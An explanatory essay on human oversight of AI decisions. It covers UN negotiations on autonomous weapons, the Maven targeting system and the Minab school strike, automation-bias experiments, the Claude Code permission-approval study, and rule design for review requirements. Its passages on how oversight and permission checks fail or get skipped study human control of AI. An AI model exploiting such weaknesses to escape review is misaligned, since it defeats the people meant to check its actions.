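The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, and is slightly older than Article 36's "meaningful human control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, battlefields and even the functions of a single weapon. Judgment also differs from control. An officer who decides to launch a missile at a particular stretch of sea has exercised judgment, even if nobody can steer or recall the missile afterwards.

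The two phrases may differ less in practice than the diplomatic dispute over them suggests. A warship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. An officer who switches them on, knowing what they will fire at and that no airliner is nearby, could plausibly satisfy both phrases. They require different things when a weapon travels far or waits a long time, because the situation at launch is then a poor guide to the situation at impact.

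### A floor under a vague phrase

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" attracted wide support because it was imprecise. States that disagreed about much else could endorse it, and its meaning could develop along with the technology. But a government might interpret it in a way that weakens existing protections for civilians. Crootof proposes using international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, as a floor. States may interpret the phrase differently, but no interpretation may fall below what that law already requires.

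Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Suppose an officer approves every strike by a drone that cannot tell a school bus from a troop carrier, and the officer has no other way to check. If meaningful control requires at least compliance with these rules, a government could not claim that the officer's approvals qualify, however it defined "meaningful", because the attacks do not distinguish civilians from fighters.

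"Excessive" and "feasible" are vague too, so the legal minimum also has borderline cases, but it still rules out clear violations. The negotiations later stalled over whether states should have to do anything beyond obeying existing law.

### Several limits in place of one scale

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The government experts' meetings in 2025 dealt mainly with what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and with the wording on human control, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

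The draft of 18 December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS handles the two separately. Its definition covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters. Later, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways in which states should provide it:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
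- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person's involvement
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command

A weapon can therefore count as autonomous even if people set limits on it in advance, but setting those limits is one of the main ways to keep it under human control. In this respect the draft resembles the oversight duty in the EU AI Act more than the UK test for solely automated decisions.

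The draft also drops the idea of a single scale from little control to a lot. Suppose a commander can send an autonomous drone on either of two missions.

| Limit | Mission A | Mission B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Tanks only | Any military vehicle |
| Area | 25 square kilometres | 4 square kilometres |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Engagements | Up to 6 | 1 |

Mission A has tighter limits on targets and duration, and Mission B has tighter limits on area and engagements. As with the bank's three reviewers, neither ranks higher overall, but a treaty could still set a maximum for each of the four.

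The limits also guard against different failures. A restriction to tanks helps only if the drone recognises tanks, whereas a cap of one engagement limits the damage even when the drone misidentifies a target. A time limit matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. A commander who has just seen an empty field can be fairly confident that it will stay empty for 20 minutes, but not for two hours.

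The draft is still vague, since it contains no figures and its standard is that those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects "adequately". A commander who must choose between 20 minutes and 21 faces the sorites argument again. But minutes and square kilometres are easier to argue about than "control", because both sides can at least agree on what they are measuring.

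### What the experts cut in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Washington Post later reported that US and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the final day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relayed the story, the diplomats removed language requiring the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

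The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the discussions and on documents it had seen. Neither government responded to its questions. Austria's delegate had already supported part of this account in public. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report's adoption, the delegate complained about deleted paragraphs and far-reaching changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute.

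The deleted language on ethics appeared in the December draft, which asked for "due regard for ethical considerations". The July version included the language on predictability and reliability, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called essential in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The provision on reviewing targets is harder to trace. The newspaper may have been describing a later version of a clause in the December draft that asked for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's targeting functions.

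Removing the word "reliable" is probably the most serious of these changes. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told states that the final report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But a commander could meet that requirement with an unreliable weapon, for example by understanding that it mistakes one lorry in ten for a tank. Humanitarian law might still forbid using the weapon, but the argument would then depend on what counts as a feasible precaution or excessive harm.

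The December draft would also have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. The ICRC explains that earlier versions limited them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and that the July version dropped this limit. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus may be a military target for only part of the day, if it carries soldiers in the morning and returns to its normal route by the afternoon.

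The wording of what remained also changed.

| Point | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of" doing so in a way that results in loss of life |
| Link between the parts | "functionally integrated" | "operating together" |
| Human role | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |

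The new word order in the last row leaves it unclear whether "human" applies to "control". In a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may matter more. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the older wording. The chair said the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network where the sensors feeding each weapon change from hour to hour, it may be impossible to say in advance which equipment belongs to the autonomous weapon, and states might have to legally review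 equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. Suppose a drone has one setting that requires an operator to approve each shot and another that does not. On the chair's reading, it is an autonomous weapon even when the operator approves every shot, so an army could not change its classification by adding a person to confirm each one.

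The definition seems to exclude a drone that can't fire until a person clicks, however little thought the person gives to clicking. In Baum and Laux's terms, it draws the line at the gate, where nothing happens without a person. That line is fairly sharp, but it excludes one of the two cases that Roff and Moyes started from, the person with the fire button.

The final report has a vague boundary between two kinds of target. The chair distinguished a class of targets, such as any tank of a certain type, from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects its own targets within a class is covered, which suggests that one sent against a chosen formation may not be. If an officer picks out a column of 12 tanks and three more join it before the weapon arrives, someone will have to decide whether it is still the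 same group.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

In November 2026 the states parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions under the convention need consensus, and the delegates cut the proposal back overnight. At around two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the second phrase.

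States will decide the instrument's legal force only after the experts have drafted it in 2027 and 2028. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, points out that the United States and Russia can each veto a binding text then too. According to Jurist, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward".

Nearly all the participants say they want human control, but they disagree about what it adds to existing law.

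| Participant | Binding treaty | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Needs specific measures in the text |
| United States | No, voluntary norms | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Russia | No, existing law is enough | Important, but each state should choose its methods |
| Turkey | No, a non-binding framework | Adds no new legal standard |
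| Austria and other treaty supporters | Yes | Humans must always remain in control |

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions on autonomous weapons, which it said could reduce the harm done in war. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States supported a UN resolution on the wider subject of military AI in 2024 but later voted against a similar one because it feared a step towards global governance.

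Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Austria, which led the push for a protocol with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, fears that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument.

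The ICRC argues for going further because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not risk attacking the wounded or those trying to surrender. The weapon would have to recognise these people, but a soldier who has just dropped a rifle may look much like one who is about to pick it up.

Turkey and Russia in effect treat existing humanitarian law, Crootof's minimum standard, as the maximum too. They have a point, because that law already applies to every weapon. But it does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets by itself, or how many it may attack before a person checks again. If each state sets its own limits, one army could let a weapon search for 20 minutes and another for 20 hours, and both could pass as human control. The treaty supporters have the better argument here, although a treaty that required "control" without defining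 it would still leave these limits unspecified.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States has been revising Directive 3000.09. Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June, in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month required the directive to be updated within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The government had not published a new version by late September, and none has come to light since.

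The 2023 version is therefore the latest public text. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. This definition depends on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make informed decisions about using the weapon. Unlike the UN report, the directive also covers non-lethal weapons, as shown in the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington.

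Tan cites the Washington Post's observation that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those that disappeared from the UN report. The revised directive should therefore help show what the United States was objecting to in Geneva. If it keeps the safeguards, the United States was probably objecting to an international text, whereas dropping them would mean it objected to the safeguards themselves. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee has approved rules for autonomous weapons, so Congress may also influence the policy.

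### A thousand targets in a day

Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, uses AI to help military staff find and choose targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, it helped to strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. This figure is often cited in the debate over human control of autonomous weapons.

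The time spent on each target depends entirely on how many people shared the work. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, which sounds like the bank employee who clicks through loan refusals.

| Reviewers working at once | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |
| 200 | 4.8 hours |

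The table assumes that one person checks each target and that all checking took place on the same day. If three people checked every target, the times would fall by two thirds. If staff had prepared many of the targets before the war, as armies often do, the times could be much longer. An average also hides variation, since a team could spend hours on a command bunker and seconds on a warehouse. The 1,000 strikes show that the campaign was fast, but they don't show that human control was missing unless we also know how many people reviewed the targets and when.

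Maven is also hard to place in the UN discussions. If a person must approve each strike, Maven appears to fall outside the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon. A treaty based on that definition could then leave out a system that proposes a thousand targets, provided that a person accepts each one. Sari's point about networks makes Maven's exclusion less certain, because Maven might feed its output to a weapon that can act without approval.

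### The school in Minab

Newsweek reports that one strike in the same war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

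The role of the AI model inside Maven is also unclear. The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, The Next Web reported that month. Even if Amodei is right about the final decision, that does not show what the person knew or how carefully they looked.

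The reported causes would lead to different conclusions about control. If officers ignored a warning about the school, they had the chance to prevent the strike, and the failure was theirs. If they relied too much on AI, someone had formal authority but used it much as the employee uses the one-second click. Outdated intelligence is the hardest cause to fit into a test of human involvement, because it can mislead a careful reviewer as easily as a careless one. An officer could have spent an hour on the file and still approved the strike if nothing in it showed that the building was a school.

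## What human reviewers change in practice

The time a reviewer spends on a file, their training, and the number of recommendations they overrule are easy to record. These records don't show whether the reviewer improved the outcome, so researchers have tried to measure that directly.

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require. Green also argued that the policies can do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting officials and suppliers avoid blame. Newer studies are more mixed. Many reviewers follow bad advice, but some reject good advice, and in one large medical trial radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists working without it.

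### Whether presence is enough

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview, leaving at most 48 seconds per CV. The researchers kept the work histories similar in quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. Each participant was assigned one round without AI, one with an even-handed AI and two with an AI that favoured white or non-white candidates.

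Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or when the AI favoured neither group. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought poorly of the recommendations were sometimes swayed by them.

Since the candidates were about equally qualified, a participant with no strong view could reasonably use the AI's suggestion as a tie-break. The experiment shows that an employer could have a person choose every candidate and still end up with choices that reflect the software's recommendations, but it doesn't show that people would follow a recommendation that was obviously wrong.

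Real companies show signs of the same problem. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO often saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to check the low-scoring ones, and in some cases nobody intervened in those rejections.

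This pattern would make any count of overrides misleading. A manager who carefully reads only the high scorers and rejects some of them overrules the software regularly, but never considers a good candidate with a low score. The employer is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because it never sees how that candidate would have performed.

The employers talked to the ICO voluntarily, so they may well be more careful than most, and the regulator did not audit them. It also looked at their processes rather than at what happened to candidates, so the findings don't show how many people were unfairly rejected. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

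### Time, effort and the fiftieth request

Recent evidence on time pressure is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably.

Many review screens make it easier to accept the system's decision than to override it. If a bank employee can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to grant the loan, the screen discourages overrides. Targets for the number of cases completed can have the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling a system should not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures how many cases they complete.

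AI agents produce approval requests on a much larger scale. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. When the agent presents a plan for the work, however, they reject 39% of them. The same people can evidently be demanding reviewers when the request is worth arguing about. (A rejected plan need not contain an error, since the user may simply want something else.)

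Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

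Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

Real users also avoid the requests. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A company that required its programmers to approve every command might therefore get less scrutiny than one that asked for approval of only ten important ones a day.

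### Training and expertise

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks that resembled their own work. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained loan officer would follow bad advice.

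*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations also made people say yes on weaker evidence, however much they knew about the task. The study measured this separately from how well people could tell one kind of case from another, which participants who knew more about the task did better.

An employer that measures only accuracy can miss such a shift. Suppose the software's recommendations make a bank's staff more willing to refuse loans, and they now turn down ten more applicants who would have defaulted and ten more who would have repaid. The staff make the same number of mistakes as before, but the ten who would have repaid were refused because the software changed how much evidence the staff required.

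In the CV experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who had worked in hiring or used AI before were also not measurably better at resisting the biased recommendations. But participants who first took a short implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job.

Training can also wear off. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an automated system erodes the skills needed to supervise it, because the supervisor no longer practises the work. If an employee assessed loans unaided for ten years and then approved the software's recommendations for five, their training record may overstate their current skill.

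### Overrides that discriminate

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether a reviewer who often disagrees with the software is a good safeguard. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, involved 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group worked without AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

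The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also shifted choices away from Italians.

Yet the reviewers often overrode the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found that they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. Both Germans and Italians, for example, favored applicants of their own nationality. An auditor who saw only the override rate would probably have concluded that these reviewers were independent. In a sense they were, but the software's discrimination still affected their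 choices, and they added some of their own.

In the experiment, explanations and a warning together were also not enough. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers had warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both AI groups saw explanations, so the results can't show what would have happened without them.

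Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported a similar result from their own experiment. People did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. TechDispatch (2025), an EU data protection briefing, lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among common assumptions.

In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals asked for guidance on when to override the software and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, neither of which an explanation of the software's reasoning provides. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so a bank that wants its staff to resist discriminatory recommendations would have to say so in its policy.

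### Why override rates mislead

Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 recommendations to lend or refuse, and 20 of them are wrong. One reviewer overrides 20 recommendations and catches 16 of the errors. Another overrides 20 at random. Each random override has a 2% chance of correcting an error, so this reviewer catches 0.4 errors on average. Overriding a correct recommendation creates a new mistake, because the only options are to lend or refuse.

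| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | New mistakes | Mistakes in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Random | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, 2%, which also happens to match the software's error rate. But one removes more than half of the mistakes while the other almost doubles them, and the bank would do better with the employee who always agrees. (The entropy-based measure of the human share can't separate skilled from random overrides either.)

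If the software made no errors, a good reviewer would never override it, and a rule requiring staff to override at least 1% of recommendations would force them to make at least ten wrong decisions in every thousand. A falling override rate can mean that the software has improved or that the staff have stopped reading. A high approval rate for permission requests is ambiguous too. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, more than Claude Code's users do.

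The useful figures are the share of errors that a reviewer catches (here 16 of 20, or 80%) and the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes (4 of 980, or 0.4%). To calculate them, the bank has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can learn this for the loans it granted by waiting to see who repays, but not for refusals, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

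One alternative does not require a right answer. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee and Alvero (2026) define "algorithmic sensitivity" as the extent to which arbitrary choices in building a model affect people's decisions. Two equally defensible models might score the same loan applicant at 38 and 44. If employees who see 38 refuse the loan and employees who see 44 grant it, the choice of model has determined the outcome, even if the employees believe they decided independently. Low sensitivity would show that employees use their own judgment, but not that their judgment is good.

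### The Swedish mammography trial

In breast screening, later tests and diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names screening mammography and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians interpret what they see.

A Swedish mammography trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening procedures in 2021 and 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, radiologists worked with an AI system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

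Doctors later diagnosed cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 of every 1,000 in the other group. This showed that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse on this measure, but the AI group's lower rate could be due to chance.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial allocated human reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

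| AI risk score | Share of scans | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | About 92% | One radiologist |
| 10 | 7.2% | Two radiologists |
| Highest part of 10 | 1.2% (included in the 7.2%) | Two radiologists, told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

The software failed to score the remaining 0.7% or so, and those scans went through the standard procedure. Every scan therefore had at least one human reader, but the radiologists did 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group.

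The design also let radiologists form a view of the image before the AI showed them where to look. They could see the risk score from the start, but the marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading and switched the marks on.

The visible risk score was meant to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* treats the same kind of shift as a danger. For the risk score, the designers chose the direction of the shift and then checked the results against actual diagnoses.

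The radiologists still rejected much of what the AI flagged. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised total recalls by about a third. Some of those rejections may have been wrong, but the number of false alarms was almost the same with AI (772) as without it (765).

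Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* points out that the trial covered one country and one AI system, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. The trial found that the AI and human readers together detected more cancers than two radiologists did. But it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how many of the correct decisions depended on the human reader.

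The same arrangement is less promising in lending, because a loan officer predicts what someone will do over several years, while a radiologist looks for something already in the image. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, most studies that found automation bias used predictions of this kind, and their difficulty can make the bias worse. A bank could still copy parts of the design, such as hiding the recommendation until the loan officer has recorded a provisional view and sending the riskiest files to two people.

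### Tests with planted errors

A bank that can't tell which real recommendations were wrong can test its employees with recommendations it knows are wrong. It takes files with a clear answer, attaches the opposite recommendation and mixes them into the ordinary queue. The employees don't know which files are tests, and the bank stops any decision on a test file before a letter goes out. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was a test of this type, and it revealed far more than the 97% approval rate did.

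Tests that plant errors in an employee's files need many cases to measure the catch rate precisely. If an employee catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. An employee who reviews 1,000 files a month, 1% of them planted, would take ten months to see 100 planted errors.

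Planting more errors would be quicker, but it would change how people behave. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read 758 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They found 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. When the same mammograms had gone through ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Some of the difference may come from the study setting, where no patient was waiting for the result, but readers who keep finding cancers probably start to expect them. A bank that planted errors in half of its test files could similarly overestimate how many errors its staff catch on a normal day.

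What the bank learns also depends on which errors it plants. A payslip that shows twice the income the software recorded is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot. If the bank plants only errors like that, it will learn little about whether staff catch subtler ones. A planted file also can't test whether staff would notice a difference in refusal rates between ethnic groups, because no single file shows it.

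Planted errors also require a case with a clear right answer. But HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is most needed in ambiguous cases. In the choice between the bakery and the workshop, good reasons support both, so neither recommendation can be planted as an error.

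## Sharp lines, open standards and graded consequences

Even if a regulator knew exactly how many errors the bank's employees catch, it would still have to word its requirement. The table applies six forms of wording to two awkward reviews. In one, an expert properly reads a very short loan file in 20 seconds. In the other, an employee leaves a file open for 31 seconds without reading it.

| Form | What the bank must do | Short file, read in 20 seconds | File open 31 seconds, unread |
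|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical line | Keep each file open for at least 30 seconds | Fails | Passes |
| Open standard | Give each file reasonable attention | Passes | Fails |
| Necessary conditions | Use a trained employee who may grant the loan and who considers the applicant's documents | Passes | Fails |
| Safe harbour | Spend 120 seconds on each file, or else meet the open standard | Passes | Fails |
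| Presumption | Prove that the review was real, or the refusal counts as automated | Passes if the bank has proof | Fails |
| Graded consequences | Compensate the applicant more, the less the employee did | Owes little or nothing | Owes a lot |

The numerical line gives the wrong result in both cases. But it is the only form that a clerk could apply from the computer log, because the other five results depend on knowing what the employee did with the time.

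A list of conditions tells the bank what to work on, but it can be stricter than it looks. Suppose a court thinks the bank is 90% likely to have met each of five conditions. If the conditions are independent, the chance that the bank met all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A bank that trains its staff probably also gives them authority, so the actual chance is between 59% and 90%. Words such as "considers" also bring back the borderline cases that the list was meant to remove.

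With a safe harbour, the regulator promises to accept any review that meets a stated test and judges the rest individually. The European Commission's market-share limits for minor agreements work this way. A cautious bank can be certain that its reviews will be accepted, and an expert who needs only 20 seconds can still pass. However, the bank has little reason to do more than the test requires, and an applicant whose reviewer spent 120 seconds not paying attention has no remedy.

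A presumption against the bank settles cases where the evidence is missing. But it rewards paperwork, so a small lender with careful staff and poor records could lose where a large one with tick-box forms would win.

### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard mainly as a choice about when to work out what the law requires. Rules tend to take more work to write, because officials decide what the law requires before anyone acts, while standards tend to take more work for people to interpret and for courts to apply.

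Suppose a regulator would spend £2 million finding and writing a good rule for loan reviews, and each dispute under it would then cost £50 to settle. A standard would cost £100,000 to write, and each dispute would cost £1,000. The rule costs £1.9 million more at the start but saves £950 per dispute, so it becomes cheaper after 2,000 disputes. Ordinary loan refusals are common and similar, and could easily reach that number. A choice like the one between the bakery and the workshop comes up too rarely to justify its own rule.

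Kaplow also separates this question from how simple or complex a law is. A rule could require 20 seconds for a one-page file, 60 seconds for a five-page file and another 30 seconds for each unexplained gap in income. The 30-second line treats the expert unfairly because it is crude. A more detailed rule would remove some of that unfairness but take more work to write and apply.

People can usually learn what a rule requires more easily than they can predict how a court will apply a standard, so they are more likely to follow the rule. That benefits loan applicants only if the rule requires the right thing. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, keeps the economists' focus on incentives but does not assume that people always respond to the law as rational choice theory predicts. For example, an employee who sees a 30-second timer on the screen may come to think 30 seconds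 is the proper length of a review, an effect that calculating penalties would not reveal.

Software changes quickly, so an expensive study of how people review this year's system may be a poor guide to the next one. The savings from a crude rule go mostly to banks and courts, but the people it misclassifies are applicants.

### Small differences and large consequences

Kaplow analyzes how to define a line, while the law professor Adam Kolber is more concerned with what happens to people on either side of it. In a "smooth" law, a gradual change in what someone does gradually changes the legal result, as turning a dimmer brightens a room. In a "bumpy" law, a small change sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch.

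*The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) gives the example of American laws that add to the sentence for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. In Arkansas the addition can be ten years. A dealer 100 feet from the school and one 900 feet away face the same addition, while a dealer at 1,001 feet faces none. Kolber calls the resulting injustice a "rounding error", because the court must round each case to the nearest available outcome.

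This distinction differs from the one between rules and standards. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy whether the offence is "driving above sixty" or "driving at an unsafe speed". A fine of $10 for each mile per hour above the limit is much smoother, although the limit is still a sharp line.

Suppose a regulator charges the bank £100 for every refusal reviewed in under 100 seconds. A 99-second review costs the bank £100 and a 100-second review costs nothing, so a clock that under-records by two seconds could add £100 to the penalty for a single review. If the regulator instead charges £1 for each second short of 100, the 99-second review costs £1, the one-second click costs £99, and the faulty clock adds at most £2 per review.

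The same problem is more serious when missing planted errors carries a penalty. Suppose a bank employee must catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors to count as a competent reviewer. Someone whose true catch rate is exactly 80% would fall short about 37% of the time by chance. If the penalty depended on the number of errors missed, an unlucky result would have only a small effect on the employee or the bank.

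Law has sometimes moved in this direction. Under the old American doctrine of contributory negligence, an injured person who was even slightly careless could recover nothing. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) recounts that most states have since switched to some form of comparative negligence, which reduces compensation according to the injured person's share of the fault. Some of them kept a sharp cutoff, so an injured person recovers nothing unless the defendant was responsible for more than half of the harm.

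Kolber accepts that smooth laws have drawbacks. In the 2016 article he lists four:

- Deciding exactly where someone's conduct falls on a scale usually costs more than deciding whether it crossed a line.
- Some outcomes have gaps that nobody can fill. The difference between no nights in prison and one is far greater than the difference between 999 and 1,000.
- Fixed penalties may give people clearer notice of what they face.
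- Limits on a judge's discretion can reduce racial and other biases.

All four apply to the loan. If an official had to set each applicant's compensation by judging how much attention the file received, the process would be slow, and two similar applicants could get quite different sums. The gaps are also a problem, because the bank cannot partly remake a decision. A commenter on *brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, made the same objection about speeding, pointing out that police cannot pull a driver 90% over.

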